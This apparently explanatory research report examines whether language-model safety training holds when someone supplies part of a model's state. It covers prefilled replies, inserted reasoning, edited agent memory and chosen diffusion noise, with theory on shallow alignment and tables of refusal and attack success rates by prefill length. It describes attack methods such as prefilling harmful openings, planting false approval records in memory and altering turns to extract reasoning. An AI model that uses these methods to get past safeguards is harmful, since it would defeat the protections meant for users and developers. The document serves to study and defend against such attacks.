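# Does safety training hold when a model starts from states it would not have produced itself?

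## What it means to start a model from a state it did not produce

A language model writes by extending a text. Ordinarily, a person supplies a request and the model writes everything after it. The software around many models also lets someone else write the first words of the answer, part of the reasoning that precedes it, or the notes an agent keeps between sessions, and the model continues from there. Similarly, image generators form a picture out of random noise, and a user can choose the noise. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and that training mostly starts from the request. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether that training still governs a model's behaviour when the model continues a text it would hardly ever have begun.

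### How a language model generates text

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampler, the part of the software that makes the random choice, draws one token and adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, treats the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities at these steps. For a text of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, the product is

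$$p(w_1)\; p(w_2 \mid w_1)\; p(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) \cdots p(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}).$$

The probability a model assigns to each token depends only on the earlier tokens and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it doesn't matter who wrote the earlier tokens. If the first nine tokens are the same, the model computes the same probabilities for the tenth whether it generated the nine itself or a person typed them.

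A conversation with a chatbot is also one long sequence. Special marker tokens divide it into turns and label each turn "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person's messages, or "assistant" for the model's replies. To get a reply, the software ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model generates tokens until it produces the marker that closes the turn.

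This report uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. The state is everything the model conditions on at a given step: the prompt, the text so far, and any reasoning or retrieved memory. In a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, the state also includes the current noisy or partly masked sample. The policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities for the next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and an action is a token. A trajectory is the sequence of states from the start of a task to its end. In a plain chat reply, each state is the previous one plus a token. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a code editor, also receives the results of its actions, so its trajectory depends partly on the outside world.

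### Whose text a model trains on

Training begins with prediction of the next token on a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text without answering anybody. Lambert gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model may follow with more questions about capitals. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, commonly in three stages, and the stages differ in whose writing the model learns from. Text that the current model itself produced is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. (Practitioners often stretch "on-policy" to cover text from recent versions of the same model.)

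In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. The training software usually leaves the user's tokens out of the calculation, so the model learns to write replies but not requests. The example responses are normally off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not write them. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, mainly from other models such as GPT-4o. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models whose fine-tuning data included synthetic examples with long reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer.

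Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response better. Some methods first fit a reward model, which predicts these judgements, and then optimise the assistant against it. Others, such as direct preference optimization, train the assistant directly on the pairs, widening the gap between the probabilities it assigns to the preferred and rejected responses. The source of the responses varies considerably. Tülu 3 included some from the model being trained. Olmo 3 relied heavily on outside text, and one set of 125,000 pairs matched answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a very small one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a second set of the same size, for which GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 open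 models.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it generates itself. The model receives a prompt from a dataset and generates one or more responses, which are rated by a reward model or by a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. In the standard single-reply setting, only the prompt comes from outside, and every later state results from tokens the model generated. On-policy distillation, a newer method, also trains the model on its own text, and a second model grades each token.

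### Refusals and how researchers count them

Refusals from chat models tend to start in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model of similar size opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. A refusal is therefore usually recognizable from the first words of the response, and Qi and colleagues argue that safety training changes the models' behaviour mainly in those words.

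The attack success rate is the percentage of test cases in which the model produces the harmful output. Qi and colleagues used the term only for tests that include an attack, and had GPT-4 judge each response. A useless model that refuses everything would score zero, so researchers also look at over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

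### Four harmless examples

A supplied state is one in which someone else has written or altered a part that normally comes from the model or its sampler. The user's request alone does not make a state supplied, since requests always come from outside.

In the simplest case, the model starts from a response whose opening is already written. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, gives an example in which a user asks for the model's favourite colour. The developer begins the reply by writing that an AI has no favourite but would pick green "because", and the model has to give a reason. Text placed in the model's own turn is called a prefill. This example is a partial-turn prefill, since the model must complete the turn. A full-turn prefill is a finished earlier turn that the software attributes to the model.

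Someone can also write part of the model's reasoning trace. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about their preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games. If a model normally chose independent games, they inserted reasoning about the scale and polish of blockbusters that stopped mid-sentence. The model then had to continue the reasoning before answering.

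For an agent, the part of the state it did not produce may be a memory. Suppose an AI travel agent has noted that its user likes aisle seats, and the user's colleague changes the note to say window seats. At the next booking, the agent loads the note as its own record and books a window seat. A web page that the agent opens during the task differs from this note because web pages normally come from other people.

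An image diffusion model begins from an initial latent, an array of random numbers that the model turns into a picture by removing noise step by step. Normally the sampler draws a new array for each picture. A designer who likes the layout of a picture of a red bicycle can reuse its array and ask for a blue bicycle, hoping to keep much of the layout.

### Supplied states and off-trajectory states

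An off-trajectory state is one that the model would reach by itself with negligible probability. Take an opening of ten tokens, and suppose that the model gives each of them a probability of 0.1 when its turn comes. The probability that the model writes the whole opening is

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10},$$

or one in ten billion. A tester who waited for the opening to appear would need ten billion attempts, on average, to see it once. Yet anyone who can write in the model's turn can place it there at the first attempt.

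Every long text is improbable in its exact wording, so an exact string's low probability is weak evidence that a state is foreign to the model. If a model writes a 100-token reply in which each token had an ordinary probability of 0.5, the chance of that exact reply was less than one in $10^{30}$. A better test adds up the probabilities of all the openings that would have the same effect, such as every opening that commits the model to blockbusters. If the sum is still negligible, the model practically never reaches that sort of state on its own.

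Many supplied states fail this test and are quite ordinary for the model. If a user asks for data in the JSON format and the developer fills in the opening brace, the model might well have written the brace anyway. The designer's noise array came from the sampler in the first place, so reusing it gives the model a typical starting point. Wang and colleagues built the difference into their experiment. They wrote 1,527 two-way questions, asked each in seven wordings and kept, for each model, the ones on which its choice never changed. They then inserted text that argued for the model's usual choice in some trials and for the opposite choice in others. Both insertions produce supplied states, but the second kind lies much further from what the model would write. (Seven matching answers show that the other choice is uncommon, which is some way short of negligible.)

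### How a supplied state differs from a hostile message

People have long tried to talk chatbots into misbehaving with cleverly worded requests. Such a message changes the state too, but it acts on the model's turn only indirectly. The attacker has to find wording that makes a compliant reply more probable, and the model still generates every token of the reply. A prefill removes that step. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $\pi$ the policy, and someone else has written the first $k$ tokens of the reply, the model generates only the remainder:

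$$y_{>k} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

Once the first $k$ tokens are supplied, their probabilities under the model no longer matter, however small. If the model would have refused within those tokens, it is already past the point where it usually refuses.

The role markers make a second difference. A user's message is labeled as the user's, and in training the model has seen many such messages followed by an assistant's response. It can treat the message as someone else's request and decline. A prefill carries the assistant's label, and the text under that label in training was almost always text to continue. Reasoning models show the same tendency. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) cites studies in which they mostly followed inserted reasoning without reassessing it. Some recent models do sometimes notice that text in their turn is not theirs.

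The same text can be given to a model as the start of its own reply or as a quotation in a user's request. Developers used to resume an interrupted reply by putting the fragment back in the model's turn. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now tells them to quote the fragment in a user message, explain that the reply was cut off and ask the model to continue.

### Why people and software create such states

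Most of the documented reasons for prefilling are mundane. Developers have used prefills to force an output format, skip introductory phrases, keep a character in role-play and get past unnecessary refusals. On 5 February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic withdrew partial-turn prefills for the final turn, saying that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most of them unnecessary. Developers can still use full-turn prefills by adding assistant messages earlier in a conversation. Other systems are more permissive. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted inserted text through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the entire sequence.

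One model may also take over another's task. Anthropic's technical guide *Preserved thinking* lists several ways this can happen without any decision by the developer's code: a router picks a different model, a second model steps in after the first refuses, or another company's model takes a turn. The model that takes over continues from a history it did not write. It may also lack the first model's reasoning, which a replacement cannot read after a refusal.

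Long-running agents need their histories edited to keep working. Compaction replaces older turns with a summary so that the conversation fits within the model's limits. Memory can also be edited. Anthropic's Dreams feature, which the company's *Release notes* (2026) date to 6 May, goes through an agent's memory store and past sessions and produces a reorganised copy, with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced. The next session can then start from notes that differ from the ones the agent saved.

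Evaluators supply states because waiting for a model to reach rare ones itself would take too long. A tester can write the first steps of a misaligned plan into a model's history to see whether the model continues the plan. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, gives its automated auditors a tool that forces a response to begin with chosen text. Supplied states also have benign uses. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gave base models that had never learned to start an agent's task the first few steps from another model's trajectory. The evaluators checked that these steps did not reveal the solution, and gave every model the same steps for a given task.

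Attackers set a model's starting state in the same ways. They can write the start of a reply that the model would have refused to begin, or insert reasoning that favours compliance. If they have access to an agent's memory, they can add a false record of what its owner has approved. With an image model, they can search for starting noise that leads to pictures the developer tried to exclude.

Some attackers want the model's reasoning. Anthropic's help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes large operations that alter earlier turns of a conversation to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, which they use to train other models. On its newest models, Anthropic checks that everything before a block of reasoning is unchanged, and by default returns an error if it is not. The check compares texts and cannot detect why they differ, so it also flags requests from developers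 whose own software compacts old turns. Anthropic expects this compaction to be the most common reason customers have to change their code.

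## Why safety training may not reach these states

Supplied states matter partly because safety training does not shape a model's behaviour equally in every state. Training uses examples, and each example passes through a limited set of states. Most explanations for weak safety behaviour in other states start from this fact.

### Training averages over the states it visits

Let $d(s)$ be the share of training runs that pass through state $s$. Let $\ell(s,\theta)$ be the loss in that state, meaning the penalty that a model with weights $\theta$ receives for the probabilities it computes there. The training objective is the average

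$$L(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s,\theta).$$

The gradient, which determines how each weight changes, is a sum over states with the same factors $d(s)$. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset sets these factors. If $d(s)$ is zero, state $s$ contributes nothing to the gradient, however badly the model would behave there.

In reinforcement learning the factors also depend on the model, since it generates its own states. The result has the same form. If $J$ is the expected reward and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after the model chooses token $a$ in state $s$, then

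$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s) \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

An unvisited state again contributes nothing directly.

Strictly speaking, a language model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle reach any text. But training uses a finite number of runs. If a model reaches a certain state once per million runs, the chance that the state appears at all in 100,000 runs is

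$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10 percent. If it does appear, it will probably do so once, and that one run is averaged with 99,999 others. For the ten-token opening described earlier, with its probability of one in ten billion, the chance of an appearance is about one in 100,000.

Successful safety training further reduces the chances to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Suppose a model begins to comply with harmful requests in one run out of a hundred. Over 100,000 runs, training has about a thousand opportunities to reward it for stopping partway. If the model begins to comply only once in a million runs, there will probably be no such opportunities in 100,000 runs. Qi and colleagues made this argument about reinforcement learning in 2024. They also pointed out that supervised fine-tuning has the same gap, because people who write example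 responses would not naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse.

Preference training is a partial exception. The rejected response in a pair may be harmful, so training can include states partway through harmful text. Direct preference optimization lowers the probability of the next harmful token in those states, but it provides no example of a good way to continue from them.

### When a learner's mistakes lead it somewhere new

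Robotics researchers encountered a version of this problem well before chatbots. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's actions. If the expert is a skilled driver who stays in the middle of the lane, all the learner's examples come from there. When the learner steers slightly wrong, it ends up near the edge, where it has no examples to copy, and may make a worse mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such errors can grow. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Suppose the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

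$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The $T^2$ term arises because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and each mistake can cause errors on all the remaining steps, up to $T$ in total.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes where the examples come from. The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labels join the dataset, the learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the learner's disagreement with the expert is $\epsilon$ on the states that the learner itself visits, the bound becomes

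$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

With an error of 0.01 and a task of 100 steps, the first bound allows an extra cost of $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. That is the highest cost possible in 100 steps, so the bound rules nothing out. The second bound, with $u = 1$, allows an extra cost of $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

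These are upper limits, and a particular learner may do much better, but the quadratic growth can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. With the same error and length, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes when the program runs on its own predictions, compared with one when it always receives the correct previous output.

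The linear result depends on the expert being able to recover from a mistake. If a single wrong action ruins the task even for the expert, $u$ can be as large as $T$, in which case the advantage disappears. DAgger's guarantee also assumes a well-behaved loss function, enough rounds of training, and an expert who can label any state the learner reaches.

Later theory found conditions under which the quadratic bound can be improved. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners that use one set of parameters for all steps and train with the logarithmic loss, as language models do. If the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, the error bound grows only linearly with length, even though all the examples come from the expert. With separate parameters for each step, the bound grows quadratically. Rohatgi and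 Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the assumption that the learner can represent its source exactly. They proved that any objective in the style of next-token prediction must then amplify error, relative to the best model available, by a factor that grows at least linearly with length. This second setting is probably closer to practice, because real language models imitate people and other models that they can't represent exactly.

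These results all concern states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes. Someone who writes the opening of the model's reply can put the model in a state that neither the expert nor the learner would reach, and even the linear bound guarantees nothing there. DAgger would cover such a state only if someone deliberately added it to the runs.

### Measuring the drift

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the states software agents reach differ from an expert's. They compared two student models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert whose trajectories both students had trained on. They picked 10 software-repair problems at random and ran each model 50 times. At every turn, they used an embedding model to convert the whole history so far into a list of 4,096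 numbers. They then calculated the Fréchet distance between the students' histories and the expert's, which grows when the two sets of embeddings differ in their average or their spread.

The distance between the student's and the expert's histories fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's own histories stayed close together, so the growth is not just an effect of comparing long histories. However, ten problems is a small sample, and a large distance does not by itself show that the student acts badly.

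A training experiment by the same researchers suggests that the gap matters. In an on-policy expert correction, the student starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn. The student then trains only on the expert's part, which begins from a state that the student produced. The larger student solved 36.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, after training on 3,000 ordinary expert trajectories, and 40.0% after training on 2,000 ordinary trajectories and 961 corrections. Training on the student's own successful runs made it considerably worse, so familiar states helped little without good actions to copy.

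Conversations can drift in the same way. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a similar bound for dialogue in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. In a ten-turn conversation, a deviation at the first turn counts ten times as much as one at the last. They give the example of a maths tutor trained only on logs of well-run lessons. After a small mistake, the tutor faces a confused pupil and a flawed explanation, a situation the logs don't contain. Letting the tutor practise on its own conversations helps, but this requires a simulated pupil, and errors in the simulation can also add up over the turns.

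*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also provides some direct evidence about safety. It describes transferring safe behaviour from a teacher model pretrained with safety measures to an ordinary student model of the same size (1.7 billion parameters). The student became more robust to attacks when the teacher graded the student's own text than when the student trained on the teacher's text. In some cases, training on the teacher's text worked less well than ordinary safety training.

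### Where fine-tuned models differ from base models

If safety training rarely visits the middle of a harmful answer, a fine-tuned model should behave there much as its base model does. In 2024, Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and their chat versions. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At position $k$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

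$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. Suppose instead that there are only two possible tokens, and that the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 where the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is then about 2.2 with natural logarithms.

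To compare both models in each pair on the same text, the researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI instruction. They computed $D_k$ along these answers and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Further into a harmful answer, the chat models' predictions were close to those of models with no safety training. The chat models' chance of continuing a harmful answer also rose quickly with the length of the opening they were given.

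A second experiment shows why changing the first few tokens is enough in normal use. The Llama base model gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote the whole reply, but for 2.1% when the researchers started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only needed to make the opening words likely. Qi and colleagues called the result shallow safety alignment.

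The models in that study are old, but later measurements show a similar decline. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones, which is still some way above zero.

Where a trained model diverges from its untrained version also depends on what it learns to do first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request in writing before deciding whether to answer. Its divergence from the untrained version spread across the assessment and peaked near the token that records the decision. Training had moved the important choice to a later position, but the two models still converged after it.

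### Why the later tokens of a refusal teach little

The visited-states argument does not explain why the later tokens of a refusal might change the model less than the first few during fine-tuning. A refusal in a fine-tuning dataset may run to hundreds of tokens, and training includes a loss for each of them.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the difference to how predictable those later tokens already are. By autoregressive consistency they mean that a base model, given enough of a response, becomes nearly certain of what comes next. Formally, for every response $y$ in the dataset and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

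$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

They assume that this holds for harmful answers as well as refusals.

A confident prediction leaves little to learn. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit. Fine-tuning minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token, and the derivative of this loss with respect to that token's logit is $-(1-p)$. The strength of the push on the logit is therefore $1-p$:

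| Probability of the correct token | Push on its logit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the base model assigns a low probability to refusing, training on a refusal produces large updates at its first words. After "I cannot fulfill your", the next word is easy to predict, so the update is small. Predictability affects the update in the same way for the rejected response in direct preference optimization, where training lowers the probability.

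The main theorem of Lyu and colleagues extends this reasoning to a whole training run. Under autoregressive consistency, each late token's contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A training step therefore barely changes the late predictions, so they remain confident and the next step barely changes them either. After $K$ steps, the model's predictions at late positions are still within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. It assumes that the logits and probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, that the gradient is bounded, and that the learning rate is small.

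The last assumption limits how far the weights can move, however long training lasts, because the permitted learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps. So the theorem covers only models that stay fairly close to where they started, and does not show what happens with heavier training.

The measured probabilities also fall well short of the idealised assumption. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave each next token. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They accept that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption, but argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words would work equally well.

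That is fair as a description of language, but it doesn't fix the theorem. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the inequality at the start of the proof requires a certain quantity to be less than 1, which is true for any probability distribution. The length of a response also matters. A typical refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat has 325 tokens. If the last 320 each had a probability of 0.5, their pushes would add up to 160, compared with at most 5 for the first five tokens. Even at a probability of 0.99, the late tokens would contribute 3.2, which is not negligible.

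Something like the proposed mechanism may still operate. Many late pushes probably concern the choice between synonyms and can cancel across examples, while the pushes at the start nearly all favour refusal. The theorem doesn't model this difference. Also, whatever the strength of the signal, the late tokens of a refusal follow earlier tokens of a refusal, so training on them teaches the model to continue refusing but teaches it little about how to stop halfway through a harmful answer.

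For reinforcement learning, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a related conclusion by another route. Let $h_t$ be the harm expected from the finished response once the model has chosen its $t$-th token. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

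The covariance measures whether the choice of token affects the expected harm. If one likely token leads to an expected harm of 0.9 and another to 0.1, training can make the second more likely. If every token leads to 0.9, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing from that position. Young calls the point after which the outcome is settled the harm horizon, and proves that later positions contribute no gradient. When a response that starts as a refusal nearly always stays one, the harm horizon comes within a few tokens.

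This formula averages over openings that the model itself produces, so the visited-states argument is built into it. If the model never begins a harmful answer during training, the formula gives no weight to whether the model could stop partway through one.

### Can training generalise to states it never visited?

The main objection to the argument above is that a language model uses the same weights in every state, so an update in one state changes its behaviour in others. A lookup table, by contrast, would have a separate entry for each state, and the entries for unvisited states would never change. Machine learning relies on this ability to generalise from training to new cases. A model trained to refuse a few thousand harmful requests will usually refuse new ones, and it might likewise learn to avoid harm in states that training never reached.

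Experiments on reasoning show that training from supplied states can change how a model behaves in states it reaches itself. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning started hard problems from partial solutions that came from elsewhere, and they also improved on problems without a supplied opening. Their token probabilities changed even at the start of the problem, in states that training had not used, so the improvement did not come only from finishing well after reaching a familiar intermediate step. A policy stored as a table could not improve this way, because it learns each state separately. But safety training needs transfer in the opposite direction, from states the model produces itself to states it would not have produced.

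*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted misleading text into models' reasoning and tested whether they still solved the problem. When the model's own first paragraph, which restated the problem, was kept, the average recovery rate was above 83.5% for all but two of the models. Models can therefore recover from some text they did not write. However, reasoning models also make and correct their own mistakes, so training may already have included similar states.

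Models may also detect harm at points where they fail to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted, partway through a response, the marker that opens an assistant turn, and then examined the model's internal activations. A linear classifier could separate harmful responses from harmless ones at the marker, even deep into the text, but the two kinds remained mixed together at the last token the model had generated. So the relevant information is present far beyond the first few words. However, the failures with harmful openings in 2024 suggest that those models often did not use it without an inserted marker.

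The KL measurements can't show whether safety training has reached the later positions. A late divergence of 0.5, as in Llama 3.1 8B, might mean that it has, but it might equally reflect a change in tone or formatting that spread through the shared weights. Young raises this possibility in an appendix and argues that such side effects are irrelevant to safety. But the proof depends on the premise that harm is already settled at the later positions, which fails if a model can do less harm by stopping halfway.

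Young does propose a useful test, which is to measure the divergence and the probability of recovery together, at several positions in a harmful answer. The competing accounts predict different results:

| Account | Late divergence from the base model | Recovery compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Each position learns separately | Near zero | About the same |
| Shared weights change, with no effect on safety | Above zero | About the same |
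| Safety training generalises | Above zero | Higher |

Young measures recovery by the probability of tokens such as "Sorry", but a model could apologise and then carry on, or change course without apologising. Judging the whole continuation would be slower but more convincing.

A stronger experiment would also control the training data. It would compare three copies of one base model: one without safety training, one trained only from ordinary requests, and one trained from harmful openings too. Researchers would search the second copy's training data and the runs it generated to confirm that it had never visited the test states. All three copies would then continue the same new set of harmful openings, ranging from ones the model might write to ones it almost never would. If the second copy recovered much more often than the first, safety training would have generalised to unvisited states,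 and the gap between the second and third copies would show how much it had missed. If the first two recovered equally often, the visited-states argument would hold in practice.

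## Responses whose opening was written by someone else

Prefilling is a fairly direct way to test whether safety training still holds partway through a response. A tester writes the beginning of a harmful answer and counts how often the model continues it. The result depends on how much text the tester supplies and whether that text is an unfinished turn or a finished one.

### Unfinished and finished turns

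For a partial-turn prefill, the software builds the sequence in this order:

1. the developer's instructions and the user's request, each in its own closed turn
2. the marker that opens an assistant turn
3. the supplied text, with no closing marker after it

The model then generates the next token. It is already inside its own turn, and often inside a sentence.

For a full-turn prefill, the software adds three more items: the marker that closes the assistant turn, a new message from the user, and the marker that opens another assistant turn. If $x$ is the original request, $y$ the supplied turn and $x'$ the new message, the model generates a whole new reply $z$:

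$$z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, x').$$

Chat models nearly always begin a refusal with the first words of a turn. A partial-turn prefill fills that position with other text, so the model has to abandon an answer in progress to refuse, which people seldom do in writing. A full-turn prefill leaves the start of the next turn free, so the model can refuse there by correcting its previous reply. Such corrections are far more common, and chat training data presumably contain many examples. The prefilled turn still has some influence, since the conversation now includes an assistant that has already complied.

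In June 2026, Wang and colleagues tried both unfinished and finished prefills in their experiment on harmless preferences. The unfinished prefill was about the first 25 words of an answer favouring the option the model normally rejects. The finished one was a complete answer choosing that option, followed by a user message asking for one final choice. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. In 12% of trials with the unfinished answer and 28% with the finished one, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice but still accepted the earlier text as its own. Part of the gap may come from the user's message, because asking for a final choice invites the model to reconsider.

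The difference can be much larger with harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 refused in about 0–15% of cases after a long unfinished opening. When the researchers sent the same text as one assistant turn and began another immediately after it, the model refused at least 90% of the time. They had to approximate the turn boundary through Anthropic's public interface, so they could not check the exact sequence that reached the model.

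### How failure grows with the length of the opening

The same researchers made the most detailed measurements of how the opening's length affects refusal. They removed a GPT model's safeguards and collected its harmful answers to requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. These answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers then gave unmodified models the first part of each answer, up to 2,500 tokens, and searched the next 50 tokens the models generated for refusal phrases.

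| Model | Supplied opening | Requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, including gpt-oss | None | AdvBench | About 100% |
| Open models, including gpt-oss | 25 tokens | AdvBench | Under 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 tokens | AdvBench | Under 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 500 tokens | Each of the four sets | 0% to 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Longest, up to 2,500 tokens | Each of the four sets | About 0% to 15% |

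The curve levels off mainly because a model that refuses less than a tenth of the time after 25 tokens can't refuse much less. Models show no sign of recovering as the opening gets longer and more obviously harmful.

Searching for refusal phrases is a crude measure because it misses refusals that come after the fiftieth token and responses that move to harmless content without an explicit refusal. Failures with the longest openings are also less serious than they look, since a tester who supplies 2,500 tokens has already written about two thirds of a typical answer.

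Studies that count harmful outputs give a more varied picture. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that the attack success rate for early Llama and Gemma chat models rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening lengthened. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, used 100 random AdvBench instructions and also found a marked rise with length. In a larger test, published in September 2025, they drew 500 requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They ran each model as released, and again after extra training to refuse harmful requests from the start of the reply. The table gives the attack success rates, with the rate for the plain request in the columns marked "no opening":

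| Model | As released, no opening | As released, opening supplied | More refusal training, no opening | More refusal training, opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 82.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 30.1% | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.7% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The released models range from 17.5% for Gemma-7B to 95.8% for Mistral-7B. These percentages can't be compared directly with the refusal rates above, because a response without a refusal phrase may still give no harmful help.

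The results for Mistral-7B come close to directly testing whether refusal training generalises to states that never came up in training. Before the extra training, the model failed on more than a third of plain requests. Afterwards it failed on none, but failures after a supplied opening fell by only about five percentage points. For Llama-2-7B, failures after a supplied opening more than doubled. The test is imperfect because the released models had already been through some safety training, and the extra training was light, with one pass through the data that adjusted a small set of added weights. Even so, the benefit was almost entirely limited to the start of the reply.

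A simple calculation shows why failure might rise steeply and then flatten. Imagine that a reply is either a refusal or a compliant answer, and that each token is evidence about which of the two is under way. The odds of compliance after $k$ supplied tokens are

$$\frac{P(\text{comply} \mid y_{\le k})}{P(\text{refuse} \mid y_{\le k})} = \frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid \text{comply}, y_{<i})}{P(y_i \mid \text{refuse}, y_{<i})}.$$

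Suppose safety training has reduced the initial probability of compliance to one in a thousand, and each supplied token is twice as likely in a compliant answer as in a refusal. The probability of compliance is then 3% after five tokens, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. More safety training of the ordinary kind lowers the starting probability, but even if it made compliance another thousand times less likely, about ten more tokens would cancel the gain. This calculation ignores differences in how much real tokens reveal. It also leaves out a real model's ability to change direction partway, which recovery from a harmful opening depends on.

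### Tests published in 2026

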